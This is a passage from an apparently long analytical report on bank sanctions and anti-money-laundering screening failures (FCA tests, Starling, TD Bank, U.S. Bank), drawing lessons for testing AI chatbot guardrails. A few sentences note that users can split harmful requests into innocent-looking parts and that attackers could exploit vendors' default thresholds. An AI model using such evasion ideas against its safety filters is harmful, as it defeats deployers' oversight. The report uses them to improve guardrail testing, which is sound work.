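Vendors often supply firms with their own copy of the official list, and the FCA found errors and omissions in these copies, caused by poor data and transfers between systems. Some updates arrived late or failed. About two thirds of the firms in this part of the work said they applied list updates within a day. Firms or their vendors had also chosen to leave out whole categories of listed names, and some firms could not show that senior managers had recently reviewed the decision. Other faults were in the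 firms' own records, where dates of birth were missing or staff had entered placeholders, so even a good tool had little to compare.

In several cases a firm had to rely on its vendor to explain why a kind of name had raised no alert. Economic theory predicts that buyers will struggle to observe a tool's detection rate, and these buyers could not explain a miss even after the FCA had shown it to them. But the FCA also saw firms that tested their settings periodically, asked vendors to retest after changes to the list or the matching rules, and traced the causes of mismatches. A buyer can therefore find out how well a screening tool works, at least for listed names, although some buyers had not tried.

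Performance on both exact and altered names improved during the testing programme. The FCA doesn't say by how much, or whether it tested the same firms again. Its feedback to firms is a likely cause, but firms tested later may also have known what to expect.

### Why a bank learns little from its own results

In their 2024–25 returns to the FCA, 70% of firms said they used automated screening and 81% said they screened customers repeatedly. Of these firms, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened.

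Few sanctioned people try to open an account at a small British insurer or payment company, so even a perfect tool would find nothing at most firms. The lack of matches therefore doesn't show that the tools don't work or that screening is for show, and screening may deter some sanctioned people from trying. But a firm that expects no matches can't tell a working tool from a broken one by counting them, so it gets no feedback on quality unless somebody deliberately tests the tool.

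The reports that firms file when they suspect they have breached sanctions are more informative, because they start from known failures. Deficient screening and poor handling of alerts were the most common causes. One retail bank processed payments for a newly sanctioned person because its rules for phonetic matching and spelling variants were inadequate. A wholesale bank's filter recognised ships' names only with certain prefixes or in specific formats, so payments that gave a name in a simpler form went through. At another retail bank, thousands of payments queued unscreened when an external screening system became unavailable, because the bank had no effective backup.

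In other cases the software worked, but the banks failed to follow up properly. Analysts at one wholesale bank, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped mandatory steps and missed the link between salary payments and ships associated with sanctioned people. A retail bank's system raised the right alerts about a customer, but the bank let transactions through before restricting the account.

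### What had changed since 2023

The FCA's earlier review, *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), covered more than 90 firms and made many of the same criticisms. Several firms did not understand how their tools were calibrated or when the lists changed, so they did not know whether they were screening against the right lists, missing names or raising too many false alarms. Some tools were so sensitive that they overwhelmed the staff who reviewed alerts, while others missed sanctioned people after minor changes to a name. Some systems could not raise an alert for certain names on the official list, and some firms could not reasonably explain why.

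The 2023 review also found that most firms could show that their systems had "fuzzy" matching, which looks for similar names as well as identical ones. Several could show that they had chosen their settings to suit their own risks and tested them on samples.

Progress between the two reviews is hard to measure because the first gave no percentages. The samples probably overlap too, since the 150 firms are all those the FCA has assessed since February 2022. The reviews' complaints can be compared, and both include over-reliance on vendors. The FCA told firms in 2023 to keep control of bought tools, for instance through regular testing and agreed times for list updates. In 2026 it still found firms that accepted vendors' assurances with little testing of their own. Test results improved anyway, so direct testing may have helped more than the written advice, although the FCA did not set out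 to compare the two.

### The European Banking Authority's figures on RegTech

The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps to coordinate financial supervision in the EU and reports on money-laundering risks every two years. Its latest report, *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025), covers all kinds of compliance technology (RegTech), including tools for checking new customers and monitoring transactions. Of the 52 national authorities that answered the survey behind the report, half identified risks in the way institutions used RegTech. The table shows their main concerns.

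| Concern about RegTech | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Outsourcing | 55% |
| Automation without adequate safeguards | 46% |
| Lack of skills and experience within institutions | 36% |
| Inadequate testing, unexplainable systems or no proof of effectiveness | About a third |
| Reliance of many institutions on a few products | 32% |

These are shares of authorities, not banks, so an authority that oversees a few dozen institutions counts as much as one that oversees thousands. A concern about a risk is also weaker evidence than a finding of harm. Some authorities (29%) identified good practice, and the EBA lists benefits such as smoother workflows, customer risk profiles that update as circumstances change, and the ability to handle large volumes of data.

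The EBA also runs EuReCA, a database in which national authorities record "material weaknesses" in institutions' defences against money laundering. In 2023 and 2024, the authorities recorded 277 weaknesses linked to RegTech, across more than half of the institutions in the reports.

*A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), the EBA's press release for the Opinion, describes that proportion as over half of the serious compliance failures in the database. An earlier news report, Couvée's *Regtech Failures Plaguing European Banks*, suggests that this can't be right if each weakness counts as a failure. It gave the totals for 2024 up to early December as 771 violations at 256 institutions, with RegTech involved at about half of the institutions. If violations and material weaknesses are the same thing, the 277 weaknesses from two years are at most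 36% of the total, and less once the other weaknesses from 2023 are included.

Half of the institutions is still a large share, but a supervisor had already reported all of them for failings. The database has no entries for banks whose tools worked. If 10,000 institutions used RegTech, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 128 or so with a reported problem in 2024 would be 1.3%. The true rate could be far higher, because supervisors inspect only some institutions and may not notice when a tool misses something. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether institutions that buy RegTech do better or worse than they would without it. The figures do show that when controls fail badly enough for an authority to record it, technology is often part of the failure.

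The EBA's findings also give little indication of whether the products were bad. The EBA describes the problem as "improper use" and "unthinking" use, which puts the blame on buyers, but it also criticises off-the-shelf products that are not fit for purpose. A bank that installs an unsuitable product without testing it fits both descriptions. The EBA's definition of RegTech covers technology of any origin, so some of the 277 weaknesses may concern tools that institutions built themselves. Carolin Gardner, the EBA's head of anti-money-laundering, told Couvée that institutions were using technology before testing it properly, which could weaken their controls. Gardner had also seen "excellent examples where it works fantastically".

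The authorities were less critical of sanctions screening. The EBA reports that they generally consider institutions' sanctions controls adequate, but it also notes that badly set thresholds stopped some systems from catching listed customers. This is roughly consistent with the British tests.

A third of the authorities worried that institutions did not manage the risk of terrorist financing well enough, and they pointed to institutions that relied too heavily on screening against sanctions lists as their only tool. This screening catches a known terrorist who uses their own name, but finding an unlisted supporter who sends small sums requires a system that monitors behaviour. This complaint comes closer to check-box compliance, because a bank with only a sanctions list could truthfully say that it screens for terrorists.

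### Starling Bank: a filter that checked 39 names out of 3,088

In September 2024 the FCA fined Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, about £29 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. For almost all of that time, its system compared individual customers only with sanctioned people who had UK citizenship or lived in the UK. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list.

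Starling discovered the fault in January 2023, when it noticed during an internal review that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. The cause was a misconfiguration dating from July 2017. The bank reconfigured and tested the system within two weeks, then screened its 3.5 million active customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts. The bank found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

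Starling could have found the problem by picking a name at random from the list and entering it as a customer. The system had a nearly 99% chance of missing it. But the bank had no formal method for testing its screening, either when it installed the system or later, and no record that anyone had ever tested it.

The number of alerts was another clue. With the right settings, the system flagged about 1.4% of customers, nearly all of them presumably innocent people whose names resembled those of real targets. Buyers dislike such false alarms, but because a filter almost never finds a real target, they are the main everyday sign that it is switched on. A complete absence of alerts at a bank of that size should have looked suspicious, but Starling produced no regular reports on alert volumes.

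The FCA knew about the narrow scope by March 2021, when it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to the bank's own policy. According to the letter, Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person whose move to the UK the authorities did not know about, and had given little reason for doing so. The restriction stayed in place for almost two years after the letter.

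Starling had also screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and had not screened all its international payments. Its review of nearly four million past payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and took until September 2024 to finish. Starling reported potential sanctions breaches to the authorities.

The FCA criticised Starling's settings, testing and oversight, and did not attribute the failures to a vendor. Independent testers found the reconfigured customer screening effective in November 2023. The fine is a poor guide to what a weak filter costs, because it was also for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after Starling had agreed not to, and because the FCA calculated it mainly from the bank's revenue, with no set amount per missed name. Even so, the FCA clearly punished a firm that had a filter but could not show that it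 worked, which is one of the observations that would count against the theory of symbolic compliance.

### TD Bank: monitoring under a flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a transaction-monitoring system from an outside vendor and declined for years to improve it. In October 2024 it agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle cases brought by four US authorities, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The most reliable account is the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true in its plea agreements. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) has more detail about the software, but the bank neither admitted nor denied the parts that go beyond its plea.

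The system used scenarios, which are rules describing suspicious patterns. When TD Bank installed it in 2008, it adopted some of the vendor's off-the-shelf scenarios without considering whether they suited its own products and risks, according to FinCEN. The bank later excluded most kinds of transaction from the system, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated network that handles payroll and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transactions unmonitored. These made up 74% of the total value, or $18.3 trillion. Many of them carried little risk, but the bank had no systematic analysis to show which ones.

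According to the Department of Justice, the bank added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, though FinCEN mentions a dozen introduced between 2013 and 2015. In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, through which customers moved more than $75 billion. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios written for wire transfers. These produced alerts only when a customer received $10,000 or sent $9,000 within five days, while Zelle's limit was $10,000 over 30 days. To trigger an alert through Zelle alone, a customer would have had to use at least 90% of the 30-day limit within five days.

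In 2021, executives told bank examiners that they were conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but an examiner would have had to ask for the thresholds and compare them with Zelle's limits to know whether the monitoring was meaningful.

The standstill was mostly due to money. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy the bank called its "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on US money-laundering controls in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. When staff proposed a scenario for Zelle, managers replied that new scenarios in the old system were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required, according to FinCEN.

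A shortage of money also changed how the bank tuned its scenarios. To test a threshold properly, a bank has to check how many suspicious transactions fall just below it. From 2018 to 2022, TD Bank did this for only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. For transactions with high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms. Adding every country that the bank itself considered high-risk to its cash-machine scenarios would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%, and staff would have had to review them. This matches the theoretical prediction that buyers will care more about false alarms than about misses.

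Three networks moved about $670 million through the bank. One deposited large amounts of cash in business accounts, sometimes more than $1 million in a day. In 2011, the bank had switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses. It intended to adjust them and switch them back on, but left them off for 11 years.

### How hard it was for TD Bank to change its software

The economic argument for competition assumes that a dissatisfied buyer can switch. TD Bank's experience suggests that switching can be very slow. In late 2016 the bank began upgrading to a newer version of its existing software. It should have finished by October 2017 but took until December 2019. At one point it refused a request for more computer memory because of the cost. The bank began considering a different vendor in late 2019, chose one in early 2021, and started to introduce the new system in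 August 2024.

The bank froze changes to its scenarios during both projects, putting off fixes to its existing tool because it expected a better one. This is a stronger form of lock-in than the one in Burnat and Davidson's model, where a customer that can't easily leave monitors its vendor less. A bank with adequate funding would presumably have moved faster, so the delay isn't a fair estimate of switching costs in general.

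In 2023 the bank compared the coverage of the two systems and, in one presentation to executives, put the difference at $220 billion of additional transactions a month, an increase of 123%. It also estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts. Executives saw at least four such presentations between August 2023 and February 2024, but took no steps to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gaps. Most of a bank's cost for better detection is the staff to review the additional alerts, and the software licence may be a small part.

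TD Bank's penalties can be roughly compared with the break-even calculation for a filter. In 2013 the authorities fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in a fraud, or about four cents per dollar. The 2024 penalties came to about $4.60 for each dollar that the three networks moved. The two cases involved different conduct, and the later penalties also covered failures unconnected to the networks, so neither ratio is a standard rate for missed activity. But after the 2013 fine, the bank could reasonably have concluded that misses were cheap, and its behaviour over the next decade fits that conclusion.

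In the second round, as well as imposing a financial penalty, the OCC (2024) restricted the bank's growth. It also addressed the flat budget directly by adding a measure to make sure the bank spends enough on fixing its problems.

### Faults of product, configuration and budget

One way to sort these faults is by whether a better product alone would have prevented them.

| Fault | Main source | Would a better product alone have helped? |
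|---|---|---|
| Long names fail without raising an alert | Product | Yes |
| Vendor's copy of the sanctions list has errors | Product | Yes |
| System excludes one-word names by default | Product and configuration | Yes, though the firm should have questioned the default |
| Starling screens payments with a tool for customers | Choice of product | Yes, if it was made for payments |
| Starling compares customers with 39 people out of 3,088 | Configuration | No |
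| TD Bank sets thresholds that Zelle payments can hardly reach | Configuration, kept in place by budget | No |
| TD Bank leaves 92% of transactions unmonitored | Budget and oversight | Probably not |

Competition among vendors could plausibly correct the faults in the first few rows if buyers learn about them, but it can do little about the last three. Any screening product would have failed at Starling if its list had been restricted in the same way, and a more sensitive monitoring system at TD Bank would have produced alerts that the bank had no staff to read.

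The default settings are the hardest to classify. The FCA doesn't explain why some systems ignored one-word names, but a common one-word name would match many innocent customers, so ignoring such names is an easy way to reduce false alarms. A vendor that wants its product to look good in its first weeks has a reason to ship it with that setting. If that is what happened, the fault in the product began with what buyers reward.

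TD Bank's software may also have contributed to its problems. One manager blamed "various issues with the install" for the lack of new scenarios, and a consultant found technical barriers to adding them in 2021. The official accounts do not show whether the product, the installation or the bank's reluctance to pay caused these barriers.

Product faults could well account for a larger share of the failures than regulators have recorded. The FCA and the US banking authorities supervise the firms that buy the tools and have little or no direct power over the companies that sell them. The law holds the buyer responsible whatever the cause, so investigators can stop once they have shown that the buyer failed to test or oversee its tool. A defect in the product then appears in the findings as a lack of oversight.

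### What carries over to guardrails

The British tests were possible because a sanctions list shows which names a tool should flag. Testers need some judgement only for altered names, because a name changed enough becomes someone else's. A firm can also compare its vendor's copy of the list with the official one and count the missing entries.

Moderation has no such list, and even researchers' labels are open to dispute, as Hartmann and colleagues found with hate speech. If a regulator fined a deployer because its filter missed 10% of a test set, the deployer could contest individual labels and would sometimes be right. A bank that misses an exact name from the official list has no comparable defence.

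Some guardrail tasks are closer to list screening. If a filter is supposed to stop a chatbot from revealing card numbers, a tester can plant an invented card number in a document and check whether the chatbot reveals it. Requests for help with an obvious scam are nearly as easy to test. Messages are harder to test when their harm depends on who is asking and why.

A screening tool that caught every name on a sanctions list would still solve only the easier part of the problem. The FCA warns that screening names and payments may not reveal breaches of trade sanctions. It describes a wholesale bank that let through a payment for controlled goods bound for Russia because a logistics company in a third country obscured the destination. The bank's transaction monitoring flagged only a later, similar payment. In the same way, a chatbot user can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking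 questions, and a test of single, explicit messages would not measure whether a guardrail catches this.

However, the worst failures at both banks were visible without an agreed definition of harm. TD Bank, for example, checked 8% of its transactions, and customers could hardly reach its thresholds for Zelle. The same kinds of check would work on a guardrail. A travel company could count how many of its chatbot's conversations pass through the filter, since a new voice assistant or app might connect to the model by another route, as Zelle did at TD Bank. It could test what happens when the filter returns no verdict, the equivalent of a name too long for a bank's screening system. After each vendor update, it could send the same few plainly fraudulent requests and confirm that their scores still exceed 0.80, the threshold it chose for fraud.

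These checks matter more if many deployers buy the same product. Among European authorities, 32% worried about institutions relying on a few RegTech products without adapting them to their own needs. If a product's default settings leave out one kind of name, every bank that keeps those settings has the same gap. Large security companies are now adding guardrails to the packages they already sell, and many of their customers will probably keep the default thresholds. An attacker who finds a type of message that those thresholds let through could use it against every customer that kept them.

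## False alarms in bank monitoring and who pays for them

In 2017, nineteen large US banks reviewed about 25 alerts for every suspicious activity report they filed. Vendors and consultants usually say that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. That is roughly right, but people often mistake it for the share of innocent customers whom the software flags, which is far smaller. A bank has to pay someone to review each alert, so it has a reason to keep the number down. U.S. Bank kept its alert numbers down for years, even after its own tests had shown that it was missing suspicious activity. When a guardrail wrongly blocks a message, the deployer's staff spend no time on it, and the user bears most of the harm.

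### Where the 95% figure comes from

The figure seems to have started with consultants. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of the vendor DataVisor, credits it to the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, cites a September 2010 PwC paper on false alarms, so the figure probably dates from 2010 or earlier.

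Redhead's other published sources are EY, Bain and McKinsey, and the estimates of the share of alerts that are false range from about 70% to 95%. All four firms sell advice to banks, so they benefit if banks think their monitoring is wasteful. Redhead also interviewed 63 people, including compliance staff, technologists and police. Their most common estimate was 80% to 90%. The research institute of the payment network SWIFT funded the study, and Redhead consults for RegTech companies. Vendors still repeat much the same range. *State Of False Positives In AML Screening* (Rees, 2026), on the website of the vendor Facctum, gives 85% to 95%.

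The best actual count also comes from an interested party. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* describes a 2018 survey of 19 of the lobby group's members, each with roughly $50 billion or more in assets. In 2017 these members reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from one alert, 96% of alerts led to no report. The true share could be lower, because several alerts can lead to one report, or higher, because some reports start with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert.

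The share also varies widely between lines of business. Redhead quotes EY figures in which 14% of alerts led to reports in retail banking, 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. EY (2018) found no improvement since 2014. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of referrals from employees who deal with customers led to reports, a much higher share than for software alerts. But employees refer only what strikes them as odd, so they probably miss a lot that software would flag.

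### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its software flags 10,000 customers, 500 of them launderers. Reviewers report 400 of the 10,000 to the authorities, who investigate 16.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that lead to no report | 9,600 of 10,000 alerts | 96% |
| Reports that lead to no investigation | 384 of 400 reports | 96% |
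| False-positive rate | 9,500 of 999,000 innocent customers | 0.95% |

Banks generally use "false positive rate" for something close to the measure in the top row. Redhead defines it as the share of alerts that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. Guardrail testers use the term for the measure in the bottom row, so a bank's 95% and a guardrail vendor's 0.5% are not comparable. On the banks' measure, the filter from the earlier example of a million messages would have a false positive rate of about 91%, roughly as bad as that of bank software.

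An alert that leads to no report may still be correct. If 300 of the 400 reported customers were launderers, reviewers wrongly closed the alerts on the other 200 launderers they saw, and the bank would count those 200 as false alarms. A real bank can't know that number, or how many launderers never triggered an alert, which is 500 in this example.

A bank may have been right to file a report even if nobody investigates it. The police may lack staff or have other priorities. Better software could raise the share of alerts that lead to reports, but it would not give the police more time to read the reports.

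### What counts as a useful report

Published figures on the usefulness of banks' reports measure it in very different ways. The Bank Policy Institute counted reports that led the authorities to contact the bank again. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted reports that were investigated, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*. The newest US figures are in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which uses data from the FBI and from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

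| Source | Period | What counted as useful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | 2017 | The authorities made a follow-up inquiry | Median of 4% of reports, at banks that keep such records |
| Europol, via Hürriyet Daily News | 2014 | Someone investigated the report | One report in ten |
| FinCEN, from the IRS | Fiscal 2025 | An investigation began with a filing | 11.7% of investigations |
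| FinCEN, from the IRS | Fiscal 2025 | The main suspect appeared in a filing | 88.6% of cases opened |
| FinCEN, from the FBI | Fiscal 2025 | An active investigation had a link to filings | 15.1% (international terrorism) to 47.6% (organised crime and drugs) |
| FinCEN, user survey | Fiscal 2025 | The user found the data valuable | 91% of respondents |

The Bank Policy Institute's and Europol's figures are shares of reports, while the IRS and FBI figures are shares of investigations. Investigators could find a filing on nearly every suspect even if they never opened most of the filings in the database. The IRS (2026) announced that its investigators had searched the data in 94% of their criminal cases. This is the loosest of the measures because it counts a search even if it finds nothing.

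The Bank Policy Institute's 4% is the median share of reports that drew an inquiry from investigators, among banks that record inquiries. The share of alerts that led to reports was also 4%, but that measures an earlier step. In a later release, the Bank Policy Institute applied the median to all 640,000 reports, which gives a rough estimate of 25,600 reports that drew an inquiry, or one for every 625 alerts. The measure leaves out investigators who used a report without contacting the bank, so it probably understates how useful the reports were.

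Accounts of Europol's finding also differ. Hürriyet Daily News, carrying a Reuters story, reported that European banks flagged almost a million transactions in 2014 and that one in ten led to an investigation. Redhead describes the 10% as reports likely to have immediate investigative value, but also cites former police officials who said only 1% to 2% were of immediate use. More recent European evidence is less precise. PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* (2024) found that British firms still had many false positives and backlogs of alerts.

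US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank, Anthony (2026) argues that the system is failing and that Congress should end it. He estimates from past years that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations, of which about 275 began with a bank's report. But an 11.7% share of 2,631 would be about 308. The 275 matches only the investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, yet he compares it with 28.7 million reports, most of which are routine reports on cash.

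A fairer comparison is 275 investigations to 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 17,500. That is still very few, but it counts only one agency's investigations. The five FBI programs in FinCEN's data were linked to at most about 20,000 reports, or 0.4% of the year's total. Neither figure shows how many reports agencies eventually used, because 464 agencies can search the database.

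FinCEN's user survey doesn't settle the matter either. All of the about 1,400 respondents were users of the database, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the value of the results. Better data may not exist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

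GAO measured how often law enforcement agencies open cash transaction reports, which banks file on cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything looks suspicious. Agencies opened about 5.4% of these reports in FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). This figure does not measure how useful suspicious activity reports are.

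Banks have reasons to file reports of doubtful value. Authorities fine them for failing to file reports but not for filing unnecessary ones, as in Takáts's model of crying wolf. Greg Baer, who led a bank lobby group, also blamed the way examiners assess banks. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, he told a US Senate committee that examiners concentrate on what they can count, such as alerts generated and reports filed, and don't consider whether a bank has helped the police.

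### How banks set their thresholds

A specialist at a leading vendor told Redhead that review typically accounts for more than 90% of the cost of an alert. The banks in the 2018 survey spent about $2.4 billion on all their anti-money-laundering compliance, or $150 per alert. The cost of an alert must be lower than that, since the total also covered other work, such as checking new customers. In a separate study of 11 banks, GAO found that reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28% of compliance costs on average.

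A bank that wants fewer false alarms usually starts by dividing its customers into groups. A restaurant may deposit $8,000 in cash every week, while a student hardly ever would. If the bank used one threshold of $8,500 for both, it would miss an $8,000 deposit by the student, but lowering the threshold to $5,000 would flag the restaurant every week. With separate thresholds, the bank can flag the student's deposit without reviewing the restaurant's ordinary ones.

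The bank then tests each threshold from both sides. For example, it might flag weekly cash deposits above $8,000 for one group of customers. In below-the-line testing, investigators review a sample of customers who deposited slightly less, perhaps $6,000 to $8,000, as if the software had flagged them. If one customer in 200 merits a report, the threshold is probably low enough, but if 60 do, the bank is missing many customers it should report and should lower the threshold. In above-the-line testing, investigators review alerts just over $8,000. If almost none leads to a report, the bank may be able to raise the threshold.

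These tests measure how many more reports a bank would get for each extra hour of review, but US rules don't specify how many wasted reviews it should accept for one more report. The bank also rarely learns whether its reports were right. One specialist told Redhead that setting up the scenarios can feel like "a shot in the dark".

Banks typically repeat this tuning one to four times a year. Specialists told Redhead that the technical work could take less than a month, but internal approval could take two or three more months. Some banks hardly tune at all, and Redhead cites a finding by Singapore's regulator that many institutions had no schedule for reviewing their settings.

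### U.S. Bank: as many alerts as the staff could review

A bank can also cap alerts at the number its reviewers can handle. U.S. Bank had used Searchspace, a commercial monitoring product, since April 2004. It set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), which summarized the prosecutors' case. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) adds that the bank had 22 scenarios and capped alerts from the six that produced the most.

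A threshold produces more alerts when suspicious behaviour rises, but a cap of, say, 1,000 a month keeps the number at 1,000 however many more customers act suspiciously. The caps let U.S. Bank manage with about 30 investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was "based solely on staffing levels".

The bank knew what it was missing because it had run below-the-line tests since 2007. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a report. At the banks in the 2018 survey, about 4% of ordinary alerts did. The banks and years differ, but U.S. Bank seems to have been suppressing alerts that were much more likely to lead to a report than the ones the industry complains about. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012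 the bank stopped the tests instead.

Another setting stopped the scenarios from raising a new alert on any customer who had triggered one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A 2013 review of just three scenarios found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. The bank also ignored alerts that its software did raise. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted more than once, triggered alerts over wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

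The bank later reviewed limited periods, mostly six months long, and filed 1,528 late reports on $318 million of activity it had missed because of its alert limits. The limits had been hard to see from outside. The chief compliance officer deleted references to them from a presentation for the chief executive, and staff did not volunteer problems to examiners. The bank's main regulator had asked for an independent check of the software, but the employee who did it was also responsible for running the software.

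U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent, agreed to a statement of facts with the Department of Justice, and the combined penalties totaled $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. Justice Department prosecutors said in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the bank had run its program "on the cheap".

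Assuming for illustration that an investigator cost $100,000 a year, doubling the team of 30 for ten years would have cost $30 million. At that price, the caps made financial sense only if the bank thought its chance of being caught and fined $613 million was below about 5%.

### Whether machine learning reduces false alarms

U.S. Bank's caps reduced its workload without making its monitoring more accurate. A vendor's promise to cut false alarms is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how many real cases the product would miss.

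Many banks use machine learning to sort alerts. They train a model on past alerts that investigators closed or reported, and the model ranks new alerts by how closely they resemble the reported ones. Some banks let it close the lowest-ranked alerts automatically. A 2018 industry survey that Redhead cites found that 34% of institutions were using new analytical techniques against money laundering and another 35% were experimenting with them.

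Redhead found the evidence for better results promising but mostly anecdotal and hard to verify. One European bank's head of monitoring said that more than 30% of its alerts led to reports, but credited regular retuning, which doesn't require machine learning. Two other interviewees had seen rates of 20% to 30% from conventional systems. Banks with poor results may therefore be able to improve them considerably by maintaining the software they already have.

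A proper test would measure how much work a model saves and how many reports it misses. Suppose 400 of a bank's 10,000 past alerts led to reports, and a model run on all 10,000 closes the 5,000 lowest-ranked, including eight of the 400. The model would halve the work but miss 2% of the reports, which most banks would probably consider a good trade.

But the model learned from reviewers' decisions, which may have been wrong. If reviewers habitually closed alerts on one kind of launderer, the model will close them too, and this will count as a success in the test. Launderers who never triggered an alert are missing from the training data. To find some of them, the bank has to review a sample of unflagged customers, as U.S. Bank did in the tests it later abandoned.

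### What false alarms do to customers

Most false alarms in transaction monitoring probably don't directly harm customers, because a reviewer closes the alert and the customer never hears about it.

Sanctions alerts are more disruptive, because the bank may have to hold a payment until someone clears it. Banks in the 2018 survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million, when they screened customers and wire transfers, so nearly everyone whose payment they held must have been innocent. The delays probably fall most heavily on people from countries with many names on the list, because someone whose name resembles a listed person's can trigger alerts repeatedly.

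Losing an account is worse. A bank that has reported a customer may decide the account is too risky to keep. US law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, so a wrongly reported customer may not know what to dispute. A 2009 memo at U.S. Bank projected that alerts would rise by 47% and recommendations to close accounts by 160%. This was one bank's forecast, but it suggests that closures can grow much faster than alerts.

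Banks also label some customers as high-risk and generally monitor them more closely. The surveyed banks had about 2.36 million such customers. At the median, roughly 6% were the subject of a report, and law enforcement made follow-up inquiries about 0.3%. The label doesn't mean that the bank suspects a crime, so not all of the other 94% were labeled by mistake, but they still bear some of the burden of the bank's caution.

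Banks have closed or limited the accounts of some customers, including money transmitters, which many migrants use to send money home. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* surveyed banks about these decisions and warned that they can affect the transmitters' operations. The decisions also raise concerns about "derisking", in which banks drop a whole type of customer instead of judging each one. When a transmitter loses its account, its customers may have to pay more or find another way to send money, even though no bank has raised an alert about them.

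Not every account closure results from a false alarm. A small money transmitter may bring in less revenue than the bank spends on checking it, even if all its alerts are justified. Statistics on alerts and reports mainly measure the work of banks and investigators, so they are a poor guide to which customers lose their accounts. Anthony fairly criticises FinCEN's annual review for leaving out the costs to people who lose their accounts.

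### When a guardrail is wrong

Chatbot users usually have no reviewer to catch the filter's mistakes. The table compares who bears the consequences of a false alarm in the two markets.

| False alarm | Who pays first | Does the buyer of the software notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert that a reviewer closes | Bank | Yes, in staff time |
| Sanctions alert that delays a payment | Bank and customer | Yes |
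| Report that leads a bank to close an innocent customer's account | Customer | It loses the business but may never learn of the mistake |
| Guardrail blocks a harmless message | User | Only if the user complains or the deployer checks |
| Guardrail flags a harmless message for review | Deployer | Yes, if someone reads the flag |

If each of the 9,990 false flags in the million-message example blocked a user and lost the travel company $2 of business, the company would lose about $20,000. The loss would be hard to see in its accounts, because some blocked users rephrase their question and others book elsewhere without saying why. If one blocked user in a hundred complained, the company would receive about 100 complaints per million messages and could easily conclude that the filter rarely made mistakes.

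Competition may therefore control false alarms less well than it would if buyers noticed every one. If new software doubles a bank's alerts, the bank will notice within days because its reviewers fall behind, but a deployer whose filter starts to block twice as many harmless messages may not notice until it looks at the log. A customer could miss a change like the rise in Lakera Guard's false-positive rate between the two BELLS-O runs.

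Sending flags to employees would protect users from wrongful blocks, but it would give the deployer the same incentive U.S. Bank had. If the company pays for only 100 of the 365 hours needed to review every flag in that example, its staff can read about 3,000 flags, and the easiest solution is to raise the threshold until the filter produces no more than that. Delay also matters more for a chatbot, because a fraudster can use a fraudulent email as soon as the chatbot writes it, while a bank's report can still help an investigation weeks after the payment.

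The banks' tests would transfer to guardrails quite easily. The travel company could have someone read 200 randomly chosen blocked messages and 200 that scored slightly below its fraud threshold of 0.80. At two minutes per message, that would take about 13 hours. The blocked messages would show roughly what share of its blocks are mistakes, and the others would show whether it is missing fraud that scores just under the threshold.

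A random sample of 200 could still miss a problem that affects a small group of users. Hartmann and colleagues found that words such as "gay" and "Muslim" often raised hate-speech scores by themselves, so people who write about their own communities are probably wrongly blocked more often. A deployer would have to sample messages containing such words separately to find out, and it may have no reason to look because few blocked users complain.

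## Experiments and cases on auditors paid by those they audit

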